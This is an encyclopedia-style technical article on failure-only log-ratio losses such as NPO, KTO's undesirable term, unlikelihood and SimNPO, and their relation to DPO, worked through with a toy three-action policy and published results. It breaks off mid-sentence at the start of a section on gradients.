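# Failure-only log-ratio losses: training a policy away from failed actions, and the relation to DPO

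## Policies, reference policies and training on failures

A failure-only loss is a number that training tries to minimize, calculated only from examples of a machine-learning model's failed outputs. Training lowers the probability that the model gives to those outputs, usually measured relative to a frozen copy of the model from before training. Researchers have not agreed on a name for this family of losses. Its best-known member is Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which came from work on making language models forget parts of their training data. The family is most closely related to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of a better and a worse response.

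### Policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. The agent's policy, written π, is a function that takes a state and returns a probability for every possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and one possible policy turns it on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. Most policies of interest spread their probability over several actions, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities.

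A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) write both kinds of policy as π(y|x), where x is a state or prompt and y is an action or response. The main difference is how long an episode lasts. A robot acts, the world changes, and the robot acts again. In the standard set-up for language models, as Lambert describes it, an episode is one prompt and one response.

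Nobody could list the probabilities of all possible responses. A language model works through a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the response is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

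A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02 and log-probability −3.91, using natural logarithms.

Real policies have too many outputs to calculate by hand, so the running example has one state and three actions, A, B and C. Before training, the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. B is the failed action unless stated otherwise. Its label gives no information about whether A or C would succeed.

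### The reference policy and the log-ratio

Those three starting probabilities make up the reference policy, written ref. It is a frozen copy of the model, and we always measure change relative to it. Which copy to freeze depends on the purpose. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it learns to imitate good responses. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also allow a previous iteration of a model that is improving in rounds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses the model that has already learned the text it should forget.

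Training uses a reference policy because the model starts with abilities worth keeping. Lambert notes that in traditional reinforcement learning, the policy starts from random settings. Little is therefore lost by moving away from them.

The log-ratio of an output is log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)). It is zero if the output is as likely as before and negative if it is less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.1, and the other 0.1 goes to A.

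| Action | ref | π after training | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.13 |
| B (failure) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

(Giving the freed probability to A is an arbitrary choice for the sake of the arithmetic. A label on B does not settle it.)

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the log-ratio, up to a scaling factor, as a reward that the policy implies. The log-ratio measures how much less surprising an output has become, in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. B has become 0.69 nats more surprising.

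For a language model, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a long response can lose most of its probability even when no single token changes much. If each token of a 200-token response becomes 1% less likely, the response has a log-ratio of about −2.01 and keeps only 13% of its former probability.

DPO and NPO both pass log-ratios through the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. B's log-ratio of −0.69 gives 1/3, and large negative numbers give values close to 0.

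### Two directions of KL divergence

A log-ratio describes one output. To describe how far the whole policy has moved, researchers average log-ratios over all outputs, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It comes in two directions, because the average can run over the reference's outputs or over the trained policy's:

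Forward KL: KL(ref‖π) = Σ ref(y|x) · log(ref(y|x)/π(y|x))

Reverse KL: KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x))

For the policy in the table, forward KL is 0.045 and reverse KL is 0.038, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters a great deal once the failed action becomes rare. If B's probability falls to 0.001 and A again gains all the probability that B loses, forward KL rises to 0.88 and reverse KL only to 0.22. As B's probability approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at about 0.23. This is because forward KL always weights B's log-ratio by the reference probability of 0.2, while reverse KL weights it by B's current probability, which approaches zero.

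The same asymmetry explains the common terms "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking". Lambert describes forward KL as mode-covering, since it heavily penalises a policy that gives little probability to something the target distribution often produces. Reverse KL is mode-seeking because a policy can concentrate on one likely region and give little probability to others without a large penalty. Work on negative examples uses both directions. The reinforcement-learning objective from which Rafailov and colleagues start has a reverse KL penalty, whereas the objective that Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive for negative examples has a forward one. The phrase "KL to the reference" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer states the direction.

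### Failures without matching successes

DPO needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice is instead a user's thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such labels are more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect.

Sometimes the data contain no successes at all, for other reasons that vary by field. When a drone hits a wall, its log contains the command that came before the impact but not the one that would have avoided it, and finding that command may take many more flights. Similarly, on hard problems with a pass-or-fail check, a program can fail its tests, or a proof can contain an error, when nobody has a correct version to compare it with. Abdolmaleki and colleagues mention code, mathematics and safety assurance as areas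 where every sampled attempt may be a failure.

For harmful replies, preferred responses do exist, but Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Negating Negatives* that they are often poor training targets. When the team scored human-labelled data for harmlessness, the preferred responses were only marginally better than the rejected ones, and a non-negligible share were toxic. Training towards toxic responses would reinforce some of the harm it was meant to remove. Duan and colleagues add that people find it easier to spot a bad response than to recognise a good one, and that current models are already good at being helpful. They therefore discard the positives and keep the human-labelled negatives. Their argument depends largely on the labels being noisy, so it is weaker where clean positive examples are available.

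Forgetting differs from the other cases because the text may have nothing wrong with it, and "failure" only means "unwanted". Zhang and colleagues give the examples of social security numbers and copyrighted novels that a model has memorised, and point to European and Californian privacy laws that let people ask for their data to be deleted. Ideally, the result would be the same as retraining the model from scratch without the text, but that is usually too expensive, so there are no ready-made examples of what the retrained model would write. A developer can invent a substitute answer such as "I don't know", but this gives the model a target to imitate, so the loss is no longer failure-only.

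TOFU, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues use, contains biographies of 200 fictional authors. A model that has learned all the biographies must forget those of 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors while keeping the rest.

### The DPO loss

Write y⁺ for the preferred response to a prompt x and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss of Rafailov and colleagues is

L(DPO) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

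where E is the average over all pairs in the dataset and β is a positive number that the developer sets. In words: take the log-ratio of the preferred response, subtract that of the rejected response, multiply by β, and turn the result into a probability with the sigmoid. The loss is high when this probability is low. Training therefore raises the log-ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

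Before training, π and ref are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the sigmoid gives 0.5, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose someone prefers A to B, and set β to 1. For the trained policy in the table, the difference in log-ratios is 0.83, the sigmoid gives 0.70, and the loss has fallen to 0.36. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. β comes from the reinforcement-learning problem behind DPO, where it sets the strength of the KL penalty.

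### From unlikelihood training to failure-only losses

Researchers were training models away from bad examples before DPO. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always picked the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each step, they chose some "negative candidate" tokens, such as tokens that had already appeared, and added −log(1 − p) to the loss for each one, where p is the candidate's probability. They combined this with ordinary training on the correct next token and used no reference policy. They cite He and Glass, who in the same year used "negative training" against generic and malicious replies in dialogue models.

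Four years later, Rafailov and colleagues included an "unlikelihood" baseline in their DPO experiments. It raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one, again without a reference policy. They ran it on a simple task, generating positive film reviews, but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were mostly meaningless. One sample summary of a forum post was almost entirely the word "when". They attributed these failures to lowering likelihood without a constraint.

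The baseline shared its name with the method of Welleck and colleagues but used a different formula, which matters for that explanation. Their method minimizes −log(1 − p), which levels off near zero once a token is rare. It falls only from 0.010 to 0.001 as p goes from 0.01 to 0.001, and it can never go below zero. The baseline minimizes log p, which drops by another 2.3 with every tenfold reduction in p, without limit. The meaningless summaries are therefore evidence against minimizing log p but provide little evidence about minimizing −log(1 − p).

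Meanwhile, researchers trying to make models forget text had adopted the same approach, called gradient ascent. It reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction loss on that text without limit. Zhang and colleagues list several such methods from 2022 onwards and report that gradient ascent alone soon ruins the model.

Several alternatives appeared in 2024. KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, dropped the pairing but still learned from both desirable and undesirable responses, though it could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable ones. Duan and colleagues took only negative examples from human labellers and used the model's own samples to counterbalance them. Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO, which is DPO without the preferred response. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained directly against failures with an added KL term, and wrote that existing methods had not achieved stable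 learning from negative feedback alone.

Duan and colleagues also removed the preferred response from DPO and obtained the NPO loss up to a constant factor. They regarded it as a degenerate case, expected it to wreck the model's general abilities, and built their own method to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues recommended NPO as a cure for that problem. They disagree partly because Zhang and colleagues were comparing NPO with gradient ascent. They showed theoretically that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, but it could still collapse eventually.

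Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what penalizing unwanted outputs contributes at successive points in training. They consider this kind of learning still poorly understood, and attribute this to two properties of the basic negative objective, which is the average log-probability of the unwanted outputs. It has no lower bound, so training has no natural stopping point. It also doesn't specify what the model should do instead.

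## The forms of a failure-only loss

Researchers have used at least five formulas to make a policy less likely to repeat a failure. Write r for the log-ratio of a failure y. The gradient of each loss then has the same shape:

weight × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the failure fastest. Training takes a step in the opposite direction. The formulas differ in the weight, which sets how strongly a failure affects the parameters at each step. The weights are most useful to compare when the failure has become very rare and when it has become more likely than it was under the reference policy. The second case can happen as a side effect of training on other examples.

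### The linear log-ratio loss

The simplest choice is to minimize the average log-ratio itself:

L = E[r] = E[log π(y|x)] − E[log ref(y|x)]

The average runs over the failures in the dataset. The reference policy never changes during training, so the last term is a constant and its gradient is zero. The other term has a weight of 1, so minimizing it is gradient ascent on the prediction loss. Minimizing the log-ratio therefore produces the same updates as minimizing log π from the same starting model and data, and only the logged loss values differ. The log-ratio can still be useful for monitoring training, for example to decide when to stop.

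The weight stays at 1 at both extremes, and the loss has no minimum. In the running example, the loss is 0 at the start, −0.69 when B's probability is 0.1 and −5.3 when it is 0.001.

The effect on B's own score even grows slightly as B becomes less likely. Most policies calculate a score for each action, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The derivative of log p with respect to the action's own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.8 when B has a probability of 0.2 and 0.999 when its probability has fallen to 0.001. Zhang and colleagues work through this case for a simple classifier and attribute the rapid collapse under gradient ascent to a gradient that never shrinks.

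### NPO

NPO passes the log-ratio through a function that flattens out as the failure becomes rare:

L(NPO) = (2/β) · E[ log(1 + (π(y|x)/ref(y|x))^β) ]

This equals −(2/β) · E[log σ(−βr)]. (The name is ambiguous: Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, use "negative preference optimization" for an unrelated method that trains a second image-generation model on reversed preferences.)

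The weight, which Zhang and colleagues write as W, is

W = 2σ(βr) = 2π(y|x)^β / (π(y|x)^β + ref(y|x)^β)

At the start of training r is 0 and W is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. As the failure becomes rarer, W and the loss both approach 0. The loss starts at (2/β) log 2, which is 1.39 for a β of 1 and 13.9 for a β of 0.1, so it can't fall by more than that. If the failure becomes much more likely, W approaches 2. The reference policy now affects training because it sets the probability at which W equals 1.

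**The limit as β goes to zero.** Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues establishes that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β shrinks. To see why, subtract the starting value of the loss, which is a constant. For one failure, this leaves

(2/β) · log( (1 + e^(βr)) / 2 )

When βr is small, the logarithm is approximately βr/2 + (βr)²/8. Multiplying by 2/β gives r + βr²/4. The second term vanishes as β goes to 0, leaving r, the linear log-ratio loss. The gradient also approaches that of the linear loss, since W = 2σ(βr) approaches 2σ(0) = 1.

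This limit holds for a fixed log-ratio. With any positive β, however small, W still falls to zero if the log-ratio becomes negative enough. What matters is the product of the two, as these values show:

| β | Log-ratio | Failure's probability relative to the reference | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −10 | 1/22,000 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | −11 | 1/59,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −50 | about 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.013 |
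| 1 | −1.1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −10 | 1/22,000 | 0.00009 |

W falls to one half when the probability ratio raised to the power β equals 1/3. With β = 1, this happens when the failure is three times less likely than before. With β = 0.1, the default for DPO, the failure must become 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times less likely.

A log-ratio of −11 is an enormous change for a single action. B's probability would have to fall from 0.2 to about 0.000003 before NPO pushed only half as hard as gradient ascent. In a long response, the change can be spread over many tokens. If 200 tokens contribute equally, each has a log-ratio of −0.055 and is only about 5% less likely. A token with a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.85. A model that always picks the most likely token would probably still write the same text.

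A β of 1 has the opposite problem on long text. Once each of the 200 tokens has become 5% less likely, W is below 0.0001 and training on that response has practically stopped. A β that suits a robot's single command may therefore be a poor choice for a page of text, and vice versa.

Nothing in the loss spreads the decline evenly, though. One name or number in the response could account for all of the −11.

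**W early in training.** NPO starts with W at 1 for every failure, so its protection takes effect late. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, measured this on the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the fictional authors. During the first pass through the data, W varied between responses but was mostly close to 1. They concluded that NPO behaves much like gradient ascent at this stage, when they saw much of the damage to the model's other abilities. Three of NPO's four inventors co-wrote the paper, so it partly corrects their own work.

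W is also a single number for the whole response, so it multiplies the gradient of every token, including "the" and "was". Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that this makes a model forget ordinary language along with the unwanted facts. In their test on the same 5% TOFU task, NPO cut a score for the model's remaining abilities from 0.76 to 0.11. When they had GPT-4 pick out the unwanted words, such as a birthplace, and applied NPO only to those, the score still fell by 74%.

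Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining damage partly to the log-probability itself, because a model can make a token less likely either by lowering that token's logit or by raising all the others. Their variant keeps the log-sigmoid but replaces the log-ratio with the average difference between the reference's logits and the trained policy's logits for the unwanted words, so the gradient acts only on those logits. Combined with ordinary training on the harmless words in the same responses, it kept most of the model's abilities and was about as effective as NPO at forgetting. The combined method isn't strictly failure-only, since the harmless words serve as positive examples.

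### The undesirable half of KTO

KTO has one formula for desirable responses and another for undesirable ones. In the compact notation of *SLIME* (2026), the loss for undesirable responses is

L = E[ σ(β(r − z₀)) ]

multiplied by a constant, which is 1 by default. The new quantity, z₀, is a baseline. Used alone, this is a failure-only loss, and some people do use it alone. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the manual page for KTO in the company's TRL training library, some users have successfully trained on rejected responses only. The page recommends a conservative learning rate for this.

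In theory, z₀ is the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖ref). Calculating it would require many fresh samples from the policy, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative. Training treats the result as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

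The estimate probably has little effect when all the data are failures. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely after any prompt, including prompts they weren't written for. If every response in the batch is a failure, the average will often be negative, which makes z₀ zero. The loss is then σ(βr), or half of NPO's W.

The weight is

β · σ(β(r − z₀)) · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

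KTO's gradient weight peaks at β/4 when the log-ratio equals the baseline, and falls towards zero on both sides. For a failure that has become rare, the weight therefore approaches zero, as it does in NPO. For a failure that has become much more likely, KTO's weight also approaches zero, whereas NPO's rises to as much as twice its starting value. Ethayarajh and colleagues see both a benefit and a risk in this. A response that the policy has great difficulty learning from may have the wrong label, in which case ignoring it avoids fitting noise, but it may also be a hard example that the policy needs to learn. If this leads to underfitting, they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

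The weights also differ in overall size. With a β of 0.1, KTO's weight never exceeds 0.025, while NPO's starts at 1. The difference matters when a developer adds a second term and has to balance the two. It matters less when the loss is the only term, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether the shape of the function matters by replacing KTO's sigmoid with other functions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

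| Function applied to the log-ratio | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Sigmoid (standard KTO) | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Sigmoid, without the baseline z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Log-sigmoid (the shape used in DPO and NPO) | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| None (linear) | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The model's performance on BBH collapsed with the linear version, even though half of the training data were desirable responses. This is consistent with the linear loss having no minimum. The gap between the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid is harder to interpret because Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the function for desirable and undesirable responses at the same time, so the gap may come mostly from the desirable ones.

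KTO is still used for data with pass-or-fail labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (August 2026) builds on it to train models to write code.

### Unlikelihood

The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, −log(1 − p), depends only on an unwanted token's current probability p and not on a reference policy. Its weight is p/(1 − p), which approaches zero as the token becomes rare and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The push on the token's logit still stays below 1, because multiplying the weight by the derivative from earlier, 1 − p, gives p. Unlikelihood therefore pushes hardest on probable tokens, whereas the linear loss, which pushes on the logit with a strength of 1 − p, pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable.

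The loss has to be computed for each token separately. A 200-token response whose tokens have an average probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If p were the probability of the whole response, the weight would be equally tiny and the model would learn almost nothing. NPO avoids this problem by dividing by the reference probability, so the ratio starts at 1 for a response of any length.

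A developer therefore also has to decide which tokens to penalize. Welleck and colleagues penalized earlier tokens in human-written text, but they also had the model write its own continuations and penalized the tokens in repeated phrases. The second method comes closer to learning from failures, since the model produced the bad text itself. They found that fewer than 1,500 of these updates substantially reduced repetition.

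They always combined the unlikelihood term with ordinary training, so their results don't establish what −log(1 − p) would do to a model trained without positive examples.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues proposed SimNPO as a replacement for NPO. It removes the reference policy and divides the log-probability by the length of the response:

L(SimNPO) = −(2/β) · E[ log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π(y|x) − γ ) ]

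where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin that Fan and colleagues normally set to zero. A larger γ demands a lower probability and can speed up the loss of other abilities. To simplify the formula, let g be the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a kind of average. With γ at zero, the loss for one response is (2/β) log(1 + g^β) and the weight is

(1/|y|) · 2g^β/(1 + g^β)

The weight approaches 0 as g approaches 0, and it reaches its maximum of 1/|y| when the model assigns probability 1 to every token. As β approaches 0, the weight approaches 1/|y|, and the update becomes gradient ascent with less emphasis on long responses.

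Setting the reference probability to zero in W makes the weight constant, which turns the method back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead replace the reference with the average log-probability per token, an idea they take from SimPO, a variant of DPO.

They removed the reference for two reasons: W starts near 1 for every response, and NPO makes the model forget short responses less well than long ones. On the 5% TOFU task, they scored forgetting by testing whether the model's answers were statistically distinguishable from those of a model that had never been trained on the authors to be forgotten, with 1 as the best score. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the responses and 0.58 on the shorter half.

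They suggest this happens because long responses are easier to forget, so NPO trains on them more than necessary. While W is near 1, a 200-token response contributes ten times as many token gradients as a 20-token response. Dividing by length removes that difference, which may be a simpler explanation.

Fan and colleagues also argue that NPO neglects text the model has strongly memorized. If two responses have the same current probability, the one with the higher reference probability has the lower W. But this can only matter later in training, because W starts at 1 for both.

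SimNPO did somewhat better than NPO on this task. It scored 0.99 to NPO's 0.79 for forgetting, and 0.58 to 0.57 for the model's remaining abilities. The difference was larger on a benchmark where a model has to forget books. Both methods eliminated word-for-word recall, but SimNPO scored 48 for the knowledge the model should keep, compared with 24 for NPO and 67 for the original model. In all these runs, Fan and colleagues also trained on text the model should remember, so the scores measure the losses combined with positive examples.

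Some of the improvement comes from the division by length alone. Fan and colleagues tried the limiting case in which β is 0 and the sigmoid has no effect, and it still did better than gradient ascent without the division.

β has a different meaning here than in NPO, because it multiplies an average over tokens instead of a sum. Take the 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.8 and set β to 1. For the part of the weight that depends on g to fall to one half, the average has to drop to 1/3, and by then the log-ratio of the response is about −175. NPO with a β of 0.1 would have stopped pushing long before. SimNPO gives each long response less weight, but at this setting it keeps pushing for much longer.

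Researchers still use SimNPO to make models forget. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) applies it to individual scientific claims and takes the average over the answer tokens only.

### The five weights on one example

The table gives the weights for action B, whose reference probability is 0.2. β is 1 unless stated otherwise, the KTO baseline is zero, and B counts as a response of one token.

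| Loss | B at 0.9 | B at 0.2 (start) | B at 0.1 | B at 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear log-ratio | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO | 1.64 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1.07 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| KTO, undesirable half | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| Unlikelihood | 9 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| SimNPO | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

NPO with a β of 0.1 is much closer to the linear loss than to NPO with a β of 1, even when B is 200 times less likely than at the start. So for single actions, the choice of β can matter more than the choice between these formulas.

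### Comparing the losses as additions to DPO

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) compared SimNPO, NPO and unlikelihood as penalties added to DPO rather than as failure-only training. Sun trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on preference pairs and applied one of the three losses to a third response to each prompt. The third response was the reference model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token. The penalty applied only while the policy gave the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and it grew with the size of that error.

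The main measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares responses. The win rate was corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Sun searched for the best settings for each penalty separately.

| Penalty added to DPO | Best penalty weight | Best β for the penalty | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 41.84 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | – | 41.36 |
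| NPO | 0.01 | 0.05 | 43.94 |
| SimNPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 46.35 |

The best SimNPO penalty was weaker at first than NPO's, even though its weight was a hundred times larger, because SimNPO also divides by length. For a 400-token answer, its initial push on the log-probability is roughly 0.003, compared with 0.01 for NPO.

The formulas may explain why unlikelihood did worst. A greedy answer consists of the reference model's most likely tokens, and many of them, such as the second half of a common phrase, have probabilities close to 1. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on these tokens, while NPO and SimNPO barely change their logits because the derivative 1 − p is almost zero. Sun did not test this explanation.

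SimNPO's ranking above NPO is less certain than it looks in the table. The five best SimNPO settings that Sun lists for this model have win rates from 43.52 to 46.35, and the lowest of these is below NPO's best result. Sun compared the three penalties on only one model and one benchmark.

Nobody had labelled the greedy answers as failures either. Many of them were probably good, and Sun leaves open when to penalize such answers. The policy also had a preferred response to learn from throughout. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which penalty to add to DPO than about which loss to use when only failures are available.

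## What DPO adds with the preferred response

The preferred response gives DPO a good example to learn from and also removes the need to calculate the partition function, which is infeasible for a language model. This term appears in DPO's derivation and cancels only because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. A loss on single failures has to replace it with an assumption.

### How comparing two responses simplifies the problem

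Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward R(x, y), a number for how good it is. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find the policy that maximizes the average reward minus a reverse KL penalty:

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖ref)

where E averages over the policy's own responses.

The best policy has an explicit formula. Divide the objective by β and write both parts as one sum over all responses:

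Σ π(y|x) · log( ref(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β) / π(y|x) )

The numerator inside the logarithm would itself be a policy if it added up to 1 over all responses. Its actual total is Z(x) = Σ ref(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β), the partition function. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

π*(y|x) = ref(y|x) · e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The sum then equals log Z(x) − KL(π‖π*). Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) includes this proof.

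In the running example, let A and C have a reward of 1, B have a reward of 0, and β be 1. Then Z is 0.8 × 2.718 + 0.2, or 2.37, and the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.801, 0.084 and 0.114.

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus β log Z(x), which depends on the prompt but not on the response. Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens.

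Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by using the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a rater prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the probability of the observed preference is σ(βr⁺ − βr⁻). The DPO loss is the negative log of this probability, −log σ(βr⁺ − βr⁻), so minimizing it makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

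The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) states the link between rewards and policies for tabular policies, which meet this assumption because they store a separate number for each action in each state. A neural network shares its parameters between responses, so it can't always set their probabilities independently.

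### What NPO assumes

Setting r⁺ to zero reduces the DPO loss to −log σ(−βr⁻), and multiplying this by 2/β gives the NPO loss exactly. The factor doesn't change the optimum. Zhang and colleagues write DPO with a factor of 1/β, and doubling that factor for NPO makes the gradient weight start at 1.

Setting r⁺ to zero assumes an acceptable answer that keeps its reference probability throughout training. Its log-ratio is zero, so the reward formula gives it a reward of β log Z(x). If that reward is also 0, then Z(x) must equal 1. NPO therefore treats each failure as the loser of a comparison with an unseen answer whose probability stays fixed, or equivalently as a response with a reward below zero.

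This can't be true of every other answer at once, since A or C has to become more likely when B becomes less likely. If B's probability fell to zero and its 0.2 went to A and C in proportion to their probabilities, both would have a log-ratio of 0.22. For a 200-token response with a probability of around 10⁻²⁰, the same calculation gives practically zero. The assumption therefore does little harm on long text as long as the freed probability spreads in proportion, which the loss doesn't guarantee.

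### When is a single response bad?

According to the reward formula, the optimal policy makes a response less likely than the reference policy does if its reward is below β log Z(x), and more likely if its reward is above. "Bad" can therefore be defined exactly as having a reward below this threshold, but a label on one response doesn't provide the threshold.

In the example, the threshold is 0.865, and B's reward of 0 is below it. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives A and C a reward of 0 and B a reward of −1. The optimal policy stays the same, but the threshold becomes −0.135. Rafailov and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent. Comparing A with B gives the same result under both functions, so DPO doesn't require choosing between them, but a method that scores B alone does.

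The threshold also depends on how good the alternatives are. On a prompt where every possible response fails equally, every reward equals the threshold, and the optimal policy is the reference policy. A failure-only loss would still lower the probability of whichever failures are in the dataset.

One way to find the threshold is to sample responses from the reference policy and average e^(R/β). *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that rare, large rewards make this estimate very noisy. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 succeeds, success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and β is 0.1. The true Z is about 3.2, but about 90% of samples of 1,000 responses would contain no successes and give an estimate of 1.

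The paper solves this by transforming the reward so that Z is known in advance. A response's reward becomes its rank among the reference policy's own responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. These ranks are spread evenly on every prompt, so Z is always β(e^(1/β) − 1). With a β of 0.1, the threshold is 0.77, so the optimal policy makes a response more likely only if it beats 77% of the reference policy's responses, well above the average of 50%. Computing the ranks requires scores for ordinary responses as well as failures.

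KTO's baseline z₀ is another way to set the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a response against everything the model might have produced, rather than against one alternative. Since z₀ is the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs, it contains the same log Z(x) term as the response's log-ratio. Subtracting z₀ cancels that term again and leaves the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. When the data contains only failures, the estimate of z₀ is often zero, and KTO then makes the same assumption as NPO.

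Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, made the threshold explicit. They trained the model as a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses, using β times the log-ratio as the score and a threshold δ:

−log σ(βr⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − βr⁻)

When δ is zero, the thumbs-down half is the NPO loss up to the constant factor. Jung and colleagues prove that the sum of the two halves is always greater than the DPO loss for the same pair, because (1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + e⁻ᵇ) is always greater than 1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾. Training on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels therefore minimizes an upper bound on the DPO loss.

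The thumbs-down half alone provides no such ceiling. With β = 1, if the rejected response has a log-ratio of −5 and the preferred response's log-ratio has fallen further, to −8, the thumbs-down half is only 0.007, but the DPO loss is 3.05, more than four times its starting value.

Jung and colleagues show that the ceiling is tightest when δ is halfway between the rewards of the two responses. In practice they used the midpoint between the average thumbs-up and thumbs-down rewards. They tested two models on two preference datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. The classifier did worse than DPO without a threshold. Adding the threshold improved it considerably and put it ahead of DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. This is fairly direct evidence that the threshold's position matters, but someone with only failures can't calculate this midpoint because it depends on the thumbs-up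 average.

Both responses in a pair also answer the same prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing and bad at coding, so most thumbs-up labels come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts. They correct for this mismatch by giving more weight to failures on prompts that resemble those in the thumbs-up data, which again requires some thumbs-up data.

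### Comparing the gradients

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

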